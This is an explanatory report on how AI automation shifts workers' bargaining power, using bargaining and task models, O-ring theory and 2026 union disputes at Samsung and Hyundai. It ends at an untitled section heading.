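# Which Groups of People Keep Bargaining Power Longest as AI Automates Work

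## What bargaining power is and how automation changes it

Bargaining power, or leverage, is the ability to get better terms from others by credibly threatening to withhold something they need. Workers can withhold labour, alone by quitting or together by striking. Employers can withhold jobs, and owners of a scarce resource can withhold access to it. A machine that can do a person's work weakens that person's threat to stop doing it. Artificial intelligence (AI) extends this effect to writing, programming, customer service and other work that earlier machines did not do. The effect is uneven, so some groups will keep bargaining power longer than others.

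An employee may keep a job for twenty years with little bargaining power, because the firm could replace them tomorrow and so can set the terms. High pay doesn't prove that workers have power either. WorkRise's *A Landscape Report* (2022) defines worker power as the ability to obtain better wages and working conditions, and notes that a firm can pay well while giving its staff no say in those conditions. Bargaining power at work is also distinct from political influence. Pensioners can vote but have no labour to withhold, while migrant dockworkers may be able to shut down a port in a country where they cannot vote. *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise*, by the sociologist Erik Olin Wright (2000), separates conflicts in the labour market, inside the firm and within the state, where workers are typically organised through unions, works councils and political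 parties respectively.

### The bargaining wage

Workers have considerable leverage when other jobs are readily available and their departure would cost the employer a lot, as The Regulatory Review puts it in a summary of work by the legal scholar Cynthia Estlund. The standard model of wage bargaining, which builds on the mathematician John Nash's work of the 1950s, turns those two conditions into numbers. Each side has an outside option, meaning what it gets if the two reach no agreement. For the worker that is another job or an income without one; for the firm it is another worker or a machine. Subtract both outside options from what the worker and the firm produce together, and what remains is the surplus, the only part there is to bargain over. Each side then gets its outside option plus a share of the surplus:

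wage = b + β × (y − b − m)

Here y is the output, b the worker's outside option, m the firm's outside option and β the worker's share of the surplus, between 0 and 1. The economist Mengano builds on the same logic in a job-search model, where the wage depends on the worker's productivity and outside option and on the state of the labour market.

In a hypothetical example, a worker produces output worth 100 to a firm and could earn 40 elsewhere. A machine could replace the worker and would be worth 20 to the firm after its costs. The surplus from employing the worker is therefore 100 − 40 − 20 = 40. If the two sides split it equally, the wage is 40 plus half the surplus, or 60. A better machine would be worth more to the firm, which would shrink the surplus and lower the wage.

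| Worth of the machine to the firm | Surplus | Wage | Firm's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 50 | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 |

When the machine's worth rises to 50, the wage falls by a quarter and nobody loses a job. At 60 no surplus is left, so the worker earns exactly what the next best job would pay, and the firm does equally well with the worker or the machine. The worker loses the job only when the machine's worth rises above 60. Until then, employment statistics would not reflect the falling wage.

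Under the formula, each extra unit of machine value lowers the wage by β, so workers who bargain well lose more as the machine's value rises. In the example, a worker with a three-quarters share starts with a wage of 70, which drops to 47.5 when the machine's value reaches 50. That worker loses 22.5, while a worker with an equal split loses 15.

How early the decline begins depends on what happens during a dispute. In another standard version of the theory, outside options only set a minimum, so a threat to leave has no effect unless leaving would beat the deal already on offer. If both sides earn nothing while they argue, they split the 100 equally, and a machine worth 50 or less doesn't change the split. Above 50, each further gain in the machine's value lowers the wage by the same amount, until the worker gets 40. In this version, workers keep their leverage for longer and then lose it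 quickly.

### Evidence that the threat alone matters

Sylvain Leduc and Zheng Liu, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, built the threat of automation into a model of the US economy. *Robots or Workers*, an early version of the work, describes the ability to automate as an outside option for firms in wage negotiations. Firms in the model post vacancies and search for workers, which is costly, and can use a robot if the search fails. Automation is most profitable in a boom, so the threat of it holds wages down when workers could otherwise bargain for the largest raises. Total employment in the model still rises, because posting a vacancy is less risky for a firm if a robot could fill it as a last resort.

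The San Francisco Fed's *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (2019) estimates how much automation has reduced the labour share, the part of national income that people receive for working. In the US business sector outside farming, that share fell from about 63% in 2000 to 56% in 2018. In the paper's model, it would have been about 59.5% in 2018 if automation had stayed at its long-run average, which would make automation responsible for roughly half the fall. The estimate depends on the model being accurate, and falling union membership, offshoring and contract clauses that stop people moving to rival firms were also factors in those years. The later journal version, *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, keeps the claim about bargaining and uses it to explain why unemployment swings so much.

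*Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* (Arnoud, 2019) provides more direct evidence by combining US survey data on wages with an index of how easily firms could automate each job. The threat of automation lowered wages even when firms did not adopt the technology. The effect was larger where unions were stronger, as the formula would suggest for workers with a large share of the surplus. The index may also pick up other differences between occupations, so the result supports the mechanism but does not establish how large its effect is.

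Weak bargaining power can even protect a worker's job. In the model of *Artificial Intelligence and Market Power* (2025), firms automate less as their power over workers grows, presumably because workers who must accept low wages cost little to keep. But weak bargaining power can also encourage automation, because an employer that dominates a local labour market can automate a few jobs and then pay the remaining workers less.

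### The task model

The bargaining formula takes the machine's worth as given. Economists explain that worth with the task model, and *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) gives a recent account. In this model, a job is a bundle of tasks. Making and selling a smartphone, for example, takes design, chip manufacture, assembly, quality control, marketing and office work. For each task, the firm compares the cost of using each type of worker with the cost of equipment or software, and chooses the cheapest option. People therefore keep a task either because no machine can do it or because the machine still costs more. In the second case, a pay rise can make the machine the cheaper option.

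Automation begins when machines become able to do, more cheaply, a task that people did before. The workers concerned lose the task, which economists call the displacement effect. Production also becomes cheaper, output grows, and demand rises for the tasks that people still do. This is the productivity effect. In the simplest version of the model, where groups of workers do not compete for each other's tasks, the change in a group's wage is roughly:

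(1/λ) × (growth in output − share of the group's tasks lost)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If λ is 0.5 and a group loses 10% of its tasks while output grows by 3%, the group's wage falls by about 14%, and wages in groups that lose no tasks rise by about 6%. If output instead grows by 12%, even the displaced group's wage rises by about 4%. The effect on wages therefore depends heavily on how much money the machine saves. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than the worker takes the task but adds little to output, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" automation.

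Wages can also rise while workers' share of income falls. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that AI has both effects across the range of existing estimates of how easily it replaces labour. Wages fall only if AI replaces labour much more easily than those estimates. We don't know whether estimates from the past will hold for much more capable AI.

New technology also creates new work for people, such as radiology and management consulting, which can counteract the effect of automation on their bargaining power. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016), in *The Race Between Machine and Man*, attribute about half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2007 to the faster growth of occupations with new job titles. They reject the old comparison between workers and horses because people, unlike horses, have an advantage in new and more complex tasks, though their model assumes this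 advantage. They also show that if capital becomes cheap enough relative to wages, firms eventually automate every task.

Acemoglu and colleagues compared 500 groups of US workers, defined by education, age, sex, race and birthplace, between 1980 and 2016. When a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wage fell by 12% relative to other groups and its hours per person fell by 8.2%. When a group gained 10% in new tasks, its relative wage rose by 8.5% and its hours by 26%. The automation in this period came from robots and office software, and AI may affect different groups.

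The task model assumes competitive markets, so wages settle where supply meets demand and nobody bargains. The economist Byambasuren objects that models of this type describe only actual automation and cannot explain how the threat of it changes a firm's bargaining position. The task model is still useful for judging whose work machines are getting better at, and the bargaining formula can then be used to judge how that improvement affects pay before any firm buys the machine.

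### When a pay rise costs few jobs

When a group uses its leverage to raise wages, employers may respond by buying less of its work. Economists measure this response as an elasticity, the percentage change in employment when the wage rises by 1%. The textbook chapter *Labor Demand Elasticities* sets out the Hicks-Marshall laws, four conditions that keep this elasticity small.

A group has more bargaining power when it has few substitutes. Firms could replace New York's unionised garment workers with cheaper non-union workers in the American South or abroad. The workers' union kept its wage demands moderate and campaigned for import limits and a higher federal minimum wage to make these substitutes less attractive. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models the extreme case, in which workers for whom AI is a perfect substitute earn a wage equal to the price of AI, and their pay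 falls as adoption spreads.

Inelastic final demand, meaning that customers keep buying when the price goes up, explains a pay gap between two kinds of American truck driver. Almost anyone with a truck and a licence can carry full loads from one shipper to one destination, so competition is fierce. Few new firms enter the business of combining many small shipments, because it requires terminals and coordinated routes. In a 1991 survey, union drivers earned 28.4 cents a mile in the full-load business and 35.8 cents in the small-shipment business. The same union represented drivers in both, but they earned 23% more than non-union drivers in the first and 34% more in the second.

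Airline pilots had bargaining power partly because their pay was a small share of an airline's costs. Fuel and aircraft cost far more, so even a large raise for pilots barely changed ticket prices. Before 1978, regulation also shielded many routes from competition, and pilots' pay was high. After deregulation, many airlines asked for pay cuts and got them. Flying took as much skill as before, but pilots had lost leverage because passengers had more airlines to choose from.

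The last condition is that the supply of substitutes is inelastic, so their price rises when employers try to buy more of them. Machinery makers already working at full capacity, for instance, will charge more for extra orders. A translator's substitute is software, which can translate more pages at little extra cost as long as there is spare compute (the chips, data centres and energy that run AI). This condition therefore gives translators little protection unless compute is scarce.

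The conditions also interact. A small share of cost protects a group only while customers can switch products more easily than employers can switch to machines, and AI could reverse that. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) give the elasticity of demand for a group's work as −(1 − s)σ − sη, where s is the group's share of cost, σ is the ease of replacing it and η is customers' sensitivity to price. If η is 1.5 and replacement is hard (σ = 0.2), the elasticity is −0.33 for a group with a tenth of the cost and −0.85 for a group with half, so the group with the smaller share is safer. If AI makes replacement easy (σ = 3), the figures become −2.85 and −2.25, and the group with the smaller share is more exposed. By this reasoning, an autopilot that regulators accept would threaten pilots more than passengers' sensitivity to ticket prices does.

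All of these conditions except the small share of cost weaken over time, as customers find other products, machine makers expand and employers redesign the work.

### Where leverage comes from

The sociologist Wright distinguishes structural power, which comes from a group's place in the economy, from associational power, which comes from organising in bodies such as unions and parties. *Forces of Labor* (Silver, 2003), a history of workers' movements since 1870, divides structural power into two kinds. Marketplace bargaining power comes from scarce skills, low unemployment or income from outside wage work. Workers have workplace bargaining power when their stopping work would disrupt production far beyond their own station. The assembly line weakened marketplace power by making individual workers easier to replace, but strengthened workplace power by letting a small number of them halt an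 entire plant. Automation could have both effects on the few workers it leaves in a process, provided the firm cannot run the process without them.

*The Power Resources Approach* (Schmalz, Ludwig and Webster, 2018) adds institutional power, which this report calls legal power, and societal power, which is the support of allies and the public. Legal power consists of rights and procedures that workers usually won in earlier struggles. It can last after workers lose the strength that won it, but governments can repeal it, employers can weaken it in practice, and it often restricts what unions may do. It may also protect a type of job without protecting the number of those jobs. For example, New York State requires a lifeguard at every public pool, but a city facing higher lifeguard wages can build fewer and larger pools.

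These sources of power act on different parts of the bargaining formula. Scarce skills raise the worker's outside option. If a stoppage at one point in the process would spread to others, the firm has less left without a deal. Organisation stops the firm from playing workers off against each other. A law can stop the firm from replacing workers with a machine, however good the machine is. In the earlier example, banning a machine worth 50 raises the wage from 45 to 70 if no other replacement is available. Silver cautions that workers with power from any of these sources do not always use it.

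### Four answers

One answer to who keeps leverage longest is workers whose tasks AI cannot yet do, because employers have no substitute for them. Another is organised workers who can halt production, because a stoppage can cost a firm far more than their wages even when a machine could eventually replace them. A third is groups whose work the law bars employers from giving to a machine, even if the machine does it well. A fourth answer is that all workers eventually lose their leverage and only the owners of computing power keep theirs. Restrepo has modelled this outcome for an economy in which AI can do all the work that growth depends on.

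## The case for workers in tasks AI cannot yet do

When machines take over part of a job, the employer still needs somebody to do the rest. The case for these workers is that the rest becomes more valuable as machines improve, so threatening to withhold it gives them more bargaining power. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued similarly in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the other 10%. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans examines when that last tenth becomes a better job and when the job shrinks and employs fewer people.

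### Why a remaining task can gain value

The underlying theory is the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. It describes work in which one badly done task can ruin the whole product, so Kremer multiplied the qualities of the tasks instead of adding them.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the theory to a single worker who divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks. Spending more time on a task improves its quality. A machine does its task at a fixed quality and frees the hours the worker used to spend on it.

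Suppose a job has two tasks, the quality of each equals the hours spent on it, and output is the two qualities multiplied together. A worker who splits ten hours evenly produces 5 × 5 = 25. If a machine then does one task at quality 6, the worker can spend all ten hours on the other, and output rises to 6 × 10 = 60. Most of the gain comes from the worker's extra time, because output would have been only 30 if the worker had still spent five hours on the remaining task. A second machine would now need a quality above 10 to do that task better than the worker, up from 5 before.

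Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. It can raise output even when the machine is worse than the worker at the task it takes over. In the example, a machine of quality 3 still lifts output from 25 to 30, and automation reduces output only if the machine's quality is below 2.5. The essay *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* sets out the general case. If a worker has h hours for n tasks, and machines of quality θ take over k of them, output changes as follows (with quality again equal to hours):

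before: (h/n)ⁿ  after: θᵏ × (h/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Exposure scores don't capture this effect because they count the tasks AI could do or speed up as if the tasks were independent. The best-known estimate, by Eloundou and colleagues (2023), is that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of US workers, and at least half the tasks of about 19%. In the two-task example, the job's exposure is 50%, yet the worker becomes more productive and the firm still needs someone in the job. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other.

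That conclusion holds only if customers buy much more. One worker with the machine produces as much as 2.4 workers did before. If sales stay the same, the firm needs 58% fewer workers, which is a larger loss than the exposure score suggests. The workers it dismisses can also compete for the jobs that remain.

In the same model, firms may automate several tasks at once. Suppose a job has four tasks and the worker has twelve hours, which gives each task a quality of 3 and an output of 81. One machine of quality 3 raises output by 111, to 192. A second adds another 132, because the worker can now concentrate on only two tasks. If each machine costs 120, buying one loses money and buying two makes a small profit. A slight fall in the price of machines can therefore lead the firm to go from automating nothing to automating half the job, with little change for workers beforehand. *Workflows and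 Automation* finds a similar pattern for a different reason, which is that workers keep doing some tasks a machine could do because the practice makes them better at related tasks. Automating the first few tasks in such a cluster therefore adds little to output, and automating the rest adds more.

### Who else could do the remaining task

A worker who produces more doesn't necessarily have more leverage. Suppose the worker in the two-task example could earn 10 elsewhere, each unit of output sells for 1, and the machine is free. If nobody else can do the remaining task, the firm gets nothing without this worker. Splitting the surplus equally then gives the worker 35, up from 17.5 before the machine. But if an equally good replacement would accept 10, the firm could make 50 without this worker, so there is no surplus to share and the wage is 10. The job may also become harder without any change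 in pay. Gans notes that AI can intensify work or lengthen the working day in ways that don't appear in payroll records.

In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) study what determines how many people could replace a worker. In their model, a worker must be able to do every task left in the job, so the hardest remaining task determines who qualifies. When automation removes the simple tasks, workers spend more time on the difficult ones, fewer people qualify, and pay rises. When it removes the difficult tasks, more people qualify and pay falls.

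To test this, Autor and Thompson compared official US descriptions of job tasks from 1977 and 2018. They used software that matches sentences by meaning to identify which tasks had disappeared and which were new. They measured expertise by the rarity of the words in each description, reasoning that a specialised word such as "conduit" appears only when the task requires it. They then linked the results to wages and employment in 303 occupations in 1980 and 2018.

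The measure is crude, but it predicts pay. Occupations one standard deviation higher in expertise paid about 18% more in 1980 and 36% more in 2018. Among occupations with similar shares of graduates, the differences were about 15% and 19%. The measure works badly for managers, whose official task descriptions are vague phrases such as "prepare plans".

Bookkeepers and inventory clerks both did routine work that computers could do, but computers took over mainly the bookkeepers' simpler tasks and the inventory clerks' more expert ones.

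| Occupation | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Real hourly pay in 1980 | Real hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Bookkeepers' pay rose by 39% while almost a third of their jobs disappeared. Inventory clerks' pay fell by 13% while their number nearly tripled. Thompson gives taxi drivers as another example in MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*. Knowing the streets used to set drivers apart, but satellite navigation made that knowledge unnecessary, so more people became drivers and pay fell.

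The pattern held across the 303 occupations. It differed from the effect of simply losing tasks, because occupations that lost tasks tended to shrink but their pay did not fall on average. Autor and Thompson then predicted each occupation's change in expertise from its routine tasks in 1977, to reduce the risk that some later change caused the result. Pay fell in occupations that stood to lose expert routine tasks and rose in those that stood to lose simple ones.

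Inventory clerks in 2018 had plenty of jobs but less of the scarcity that gives workers leverage. The bookkeepers' gain is harder to interpret because the figures compare averages for different people almost four decades apart. If the least skilled bookkeepers left, average pay could have risen without anyone winning better terms. Autor and Thompson also acknowledge that employment may have fallen because demand for bookkeeping was limited, rather than because few people qualified. Their model does not include bargaining. The study is good evidence that scarce expertise raises pay, but weaker evidence that the remaining workers could demand more.

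Their model also suggests how long an occupation's advantage might last. In the model, machines take over simple tasks before expert ones. Workers gain while machines take over the easier tasks in their occupation. Once a machine can do the hardest task, anyone can enter the occupation, and pay falls to the level of other work that requires no expertise. People with the rarest skills keep their advantage longest, but only because the model assumes that machines acquire those skills last.

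AI may not follow that order. Autor and Thompson argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026) that automating an occupation's most complex tasks opens it to more people, and their arrival tends to lower wages even though productivity rises. For example, if AI could draft a difficult contract but not reassure a nervous client, lawyers would keep a task that AI cannot do, but many people without law degrees could do it too.

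### When employers redraw the job

The argument so far assumes that people keep any task they do better than a machine. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, show why they might not. A data scientist, for instance, may find data, analyse it and draft a report. If AI does all three steps, the data scientist needs to check only the report. Demirer and colleagues call this an AI chain. Checking once for the whole chain saves human time, but a mistake at any step means starting again.

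In one of their examples, the middle of three steps takes a person 6 units of time. AI succeeds at that step only 30% of the time and each attempt takes 3.5 units to check, so using AI for that step alone would take almost 12 units on average. But AI is 95% reliable at the step before, which takes a person 25 units, and 90% reliable at the step after. Choosing the best option for each step separately takes 35.4 units of human time. Giving AI all three steps and checking only the final result takes 15.6, even with repeated attempts, so the firm automates the middle step even though a person is the better choice for that step alone.

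A task that is hard for AI protects a worker more when it falls between tasks that AI does well. Demirer and colleagues compare two orderings of the same four steps, two of which are easy for AI and two of which are hard. Both orderings have the same average exposure to AI. When easy and hard steps alternate, the firm uses no AI and the work takes 28 units of human time. When the easy steps are next to each other, the firm has AI do them in one sequence, and the total falls to about 24.

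Some evidence suggests that people already use AI this way. Demirer and colleagues combined a US database of tasks in more than 850 occupations with records of how people used Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. A language model put each occupation's tasks in order. AI did about 13% of the tasks. Its runs averaged 1.45 tasks, which is longer than chance would produce. Among similar tasks, AI was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to do one if it also did the task next to it.

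Scattered tasks may slow automation across a whole workflow. In 525 business processes whose order practitioners had recorded, AI did a smaller share of the work where the steps suited to it were more scattered. The data on occupations showed no clear effect, perhaps because the order of tasks was estimated with a language model. All of these results are correlations, and the short runs of AI steps suggest that most chains have yet to form.

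Over a longer period, employers can also change which tasks belong to which job. A broad job is expensive because the firm pays for all of a worker's skills even while the worker uses only one of them. Narrow jobs avoid that expense, but workers must hand work over to each other. AI can reduce both drawbacks, so Demirer and colleagues do not predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models a job's wage as depending on its most expert task, so whether automation splits or widens a job matters for the worker's leverage. Automation splits a job when the machine has standardised interfaces, so that others can easily take over its output. It can widen a job when running the machine requires knowledge that the jobholder already has. For example, a hospital that uses AI to read scans could ask its radiologists both to advise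 other doctors and to oversee the AI, or it could give the oversight to a separate specialist. Radiologists' leverage would then depend partly on the hospital's choice.

Some senior workers may keep their leverage at the expense of junior ones. Gans finds that protecting a bundle of tasks can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to do the automated part. Entrants then lose a way of reaching the top job.

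Employers can also find another way to make the product. In *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*, the economists Andrey Fradkin and Seth Benzell find the O-ring theory convincing for individual workers but much less so for whole economies. They note that a trip to space in the 1980s depended on the shuttle and therefore on its seals. Several kinds of spacecraft now make the trip, so a weak part in one of them matters less. Similarly, a group of workers essential to one production process may lose that position when a rival process succeeds.

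### When a machine could do the last task too

In the O-ring model, a worker is in the strongest position when no machine can do their remaining task. That position weakens well before a machine can do the task as well as the worker. The table uses the earlier example of a worker with two tasks, ten hours and an offer of 10 elsewhere. It assumes that no other worker can step in, machines are free, and the two sides split the surplus equally.

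| Machine quality | Output with the worker | Wage if machines can do only one task | Output without the worker if machines can do both | Wage if machines can do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 25 | 17.5 | 0 | 17.5 |
| 6 | 60 | 35 | 36 | 17 |
| 8 | 80 | 45 | 64 | 13 |
| 9 | 90 | 50 | 81 | Firm replaces the worker |

At quality 6, the worker does the same work and produces the same output in both cases, but earns 35 when the firm cannot carry on alone and 17 when it can. The 17 is slightly less than the worker earned before the first machine, even though the worker is now far more productive. At quality 9, the worker still does the remaining task better than the machine, with a quality of 10. But the worker adds only 9 to output and would not stay for less than 10, so the firm lets the worker go.

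Gans himself cautions that if full automation becomes credible, its effect on wages is harder to predict, because the worker's contribution may grow while the firm's outside option improves. His work with Goldfarb therefore supports the case for these workers only while some task remains that the firm could not automate.

High wages for the last task also give firms a reason to automate it. In the example, a second machine of quality 6 would cut the wage from 35 to 17, so the firm would pay up to 18 for the machine even if it never used it. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* points to a similar incentive when the firm does replace workers. A firm that spends $10 million to automate one of twenty tasks still has to pay someone to do the other nineteen, but if it spends the same amount on the only task left, it saves the whole wage.

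The essay therefore argues that truck drivers are more at risk than management consultants, although exposure scores suggest the opposite. About 3 million Americans drive trucks for a living, and on long routes the job consists mostly of driving. A system that drives reliably could replace the driver. A consultant gathers information, analyses it, prepares presentations and deals with clients, so software that takes over the analysis leaves more time for clients. The comparison assumes that the consultant's tasks remain part of one job, but a firm could instead give the client work to fewer people.

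Automation can also reduce a job with many tasks to a job with one. A reader commenting on the essay points out that as other companies develop tools for most of a consultant's tasks, each firm would have only the last one left to automate. Consultants would become more valuable until their firm automated that task, and might then lose their jobs abruptly. Rising pay would therefore be a poor sign of how long their leverage will last, and even a large premium on skills that AI lacks could be temporary. Workers in this position can probably demand the most shortly before automating the last task becomes a credible prospect, but the firm may be able to reverse a pay rise won then.

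## The case for organised workers who can halt production

Workers who can stop a whole plant may keep their leverage longer than those who do the last unautomated task in a job, who lose it once a machine could credibly take over that task. A strike does damage within days, long before an employer could automate the plant. An employer that expects to automate a factory by 2031 still needs people to run it this week. On this view, skill matters less than position and organisation, because a group needs to be able to stop something expensive and enough of its members have to stop together.

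### What makes a stoppage expensive

Suppose 1,000 workers threaten to close a factory for 20 days. The factory earns 10 million a day, after subtracting the costs it would save by closing. Finished goods in the warehouse can fill the first 5 days of orders, so the firm loses 15 days of earnings, or 150 million. If managers, temporary staff or another plant can supply 60% of normal output, the loss falls to 60 million. More generally:

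loss = L × (1 − r) × (T − S)

L is what the firm earns per day, r is the share of output it can replace, T is the length of the strike in days, and S is the number of days that stocks last. The true loss is smaller if the firm can catch up by working overtime, and larger if customers leave permanently.

The firm's loss of 150 million comes to 150,000 per striker, while a striker who earns 200 a day loses only 4,000 in wages. One person striking alone would cost the firm very little, because colleagues could cover the work. The threat therefore depends on people joining a strike even though they would get the same raise by staying at work. If enough of them stay to keep the factory at half its normal output, the firm's loss halves.

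### Samsung Electronics in 2026

Samsung makes about a third of the world's DRAM, the memory used in phones, computers and servers (Gioino, 2026, *A 45,000-person labor strike at Samsung's memory chip plants*). It is one of only three companies that make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which AI processors need. Its chip workers received no performance bonus in 2024 because their division had been losing money. By early 2026, demand from AI data centres had raised the company's quarterly operating profit roughly eightfold.

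The Samsung dispute began with a pay deal at SK Hynix, the other large Korean memory maker. In September 2025 SK Hynix agreed to give its staff 10% of operating profit every year for ten years, with no cap. Based on forecasts for 2026, that would be as much as $477,000 for each of about 35,000 workers. JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* reports that membership of Samsung's largest union then rose from about 6,300 in September 2025 to over 76,000 in April 2026. By then the union included well over half of Samsung's Korean workforce.

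In those seven months, Samsung's workers had organised and their work had become far more profitable, but they hadn't become much more skilled. Skill still mattered. The union's chairman, Choi Seung-ho, said about 200 employees had left for SK Hynix in four months, so some workers could get good jobs elsewhere as well as strike.

Samsung's union asked for 15% of operating profit, a 7% raise and an end to the bonus cap of half of base salary. Management offered about 13%, but only for 2026. According to The Next Web's *Samsung wants its union back at the table*, the main dispute was over whether the company would write a permanent formula into the contract. The union called an 18-day strike from 21 May, which about 45,000 people planned to join.

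A strike at a chip plant can do the company a lot of damage. Samsung risked having to scrap any silicon wafers left half-finished, at about $20,000 each, so it began feeding fewer into its lines beforehand. It had already sold its whole 2026 output of HBM4, its newest high-bandwidth memory, which left little room to make up lost production later. Customers also had few alternatives. Earlier in the year, Samsung reportedly opened talks with Apple by asking for double the old price for memory, and Apple accepted at once.

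Estimates of the damage varied widely. South Korea's prime minister, Kim Min-seok, put the direct loss at up to 1 trillion won ($668 million) a day, Reuters reported. The unions' figure was more than 1 trillion, according to DW. JPMorgan's estimate was much lower, at a little over 4 trillion won in lost revenue for all 18 days, while industry estimates of the total ranged from 30 trillion to 100 trillion. Both the union and the government, which was preparing to intervene, had an interest in a large number.

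Whether Samsung had good reason to give way depends on which estimate of the strike's cost is used. Annual profit was expected to reach about 300 trillion won, so the difference between 13% and 15% of it was worth roughly 6 trillion won a year. At 1 trillion won a day, an 18-day strike would have cost 18 trillion won, equal to three years of that difference. On JPMorgan's figure, the strike would have cost less than one year's difference.

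Neither calculation includes lost customers. Song Heon-jae, an economist quoted in Daum's *Samsung strike could shake trust in chip supply chain, economist warns*, considered them a greater risk than the lost output. Samsung had reason to worry because its share of the HBM market had fallen to 17% in 2025 while its chips struggled to pass Nvidia's tests, and it had only recently begun to recover.

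The state limited what the unions could do. ARY News' *Samsung Electronics, union hold last-ditch talks to avert strike* reports that a court ordered them to keep safety work going and prevent damage to materials, with fines of 100 million won a day for each of the two main unions. The fine was tiny beside the claimed losses, but obeying the order would have made the strike less costly to Samsung. Ministers also threatened emergency arbitration, which suspends a strike for 30 days. The labour minister then joined the talks, and the two sides settled hours before the deadline. A stoppage that could hurt a whole economy gives the government a reason to step in, so this kind of leverage depends partly on bargaining law.

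Union members approved the deal on 27 May, with 74% of 62,616 votes in favour. Samsung will set aside 10.5% of its chip division's operating profit for bonuses paid in shares, according to Jin and Kim's *Samsung workers approve pay deal, shares surge* (2026). AFP's *Samsung workers approve bonus deal after big AI profits* (2026) reports a further 1.5% in cash. The 12% total is slightly less than management had offered for a single year, but the new scheme runs for ten years. AFP puts the 2026 bonus at roughly $370,000 for each of about 78,000 employees. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung chip workers vote to accept $340,000 average bonus* gives a lower average, based on a Bloomberg forecast.

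### Who gained less at Samsung

The gains were very uneven. Workers in the memory business could expect up to 600 million won (about $400,000), while those in the foundry, which makes chips for other companies, could expect about 200 million won, according to Financial News (2026). Staff who make phones, televisions and household appliances were due about 6 million won (about $4,000).

Foundry workers got a bonus about a third the size of memory workers'. The profits came from memory, so a stoppage there threatened the most money. Skill and the ability to stop a line don't explain the gap. Foundry workers also make chips in highly specialised plants, and they stopped more of their production during a one-day walkout in April, when output in the affected shift fell by 58% in the foundry and 18% in memory.

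The settlement also weakened the organisation that won it. In a smaller union, whose members mostly work outside the chip business, only about 21% approved the deal. Tom's Hardware reports that resentful staff then slowed their work in the foundry and in chip packaging, a step HBM production requires. *삼성전자 초기업노조 결국 '과반' 지위 잃어…2·3 노조는 세불리기* (김, 2026) reports that by 4 June the largest union had shrunk to 58,270 members and no longer represented a majority of employees. *삼성전자, 이달에만 제6·제7노조 연이어 설립 추진* (류, 2026) reports that employees filed papers for a sixth union and then a seventh in November. A divided workforce might find it harder to make the same threat again, even though the plants are as vulnerable as before.

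### Hyundai and the Atlas robot

Samsung's workers bargained over money, while the union at Hyundai Motor, South Korea's largest carmaker, also tried to win control over machines. Early in 2026 the company's parent group announced that it would use Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, in its factories. It plans to start in 2028 at a plant in the US state of Georgia and then use the robots at other sites. The union responded that no robot would enter a plant without its agreement.

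For the annual wage talks, the Hyundai Motor union demanded guaranteed employment and working conditions in connection with AI. It also wanted a later retirement age and bonuses equal to 30% of the previous year's net profit, or more than 3 trillion won in total. On 24 June, more than 86% of its roughly 40,000 members voted to strike (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*).

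The union began partial strikes on 13 July. By 21 August it had stopped work 15 times, for a total of 60 hours, and the last stoppage was its first full-day strike in ten years. Yonhap's *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) reports industry sources' estimate that the company lost production of about 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won in sales. Lee's *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (2026) gives Hyundai's own, lower estimate of more than 1 trillion won. By these estimates, six weeks of strikes cost Hyundai about as much as the prime minister expected Samsung to lose in one to three days.

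The two sides reached a deal on 25 August, and members approved it with 61.55% of the vote (최, 2026, *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원*). Monthly base pay rises by 100,000 won ($72). Each worker also gets a bonus of four months' base pay, another 12.7 million won (about $9,200) and 15 shares. The company will drop its damages claims against the union, and the retirement age will rise if the law changes.

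Hyundai Motor's union did not get its veto. On AI, the company agreed only to discuss employment when it launches new businesses, according to AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026). The company also promised to share information about new projects and said both sides now regarded robotics as essential to its future.

Hyundai agreed to hire 500 production workers by the end of 2028. In *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협*, 권 and 황 (2026) describe this as a compromise in which the two sides traded the pace of automation against job security. The company conceded little, because the new jobs equal about 1.3% of the union's membership and the published terms set no minimum size for the workforce, so more people could retire than the company hires.

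Location probably weakened the union's position on robots, because its members can stop plants in South Korea but the first robots will work in Georgia. Hyundai also had less profit to share than Samsung, with second-quarter operating profit down 20.8% from a year earlier. The union won only part of what it wanted on pay too, according to AFP's *Hyundai reaches tentative deal with workers after strikes* (2026). The outcome therefore doesn't prove that a veto is always harder to win than money.

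### Two American contracts that limit machines

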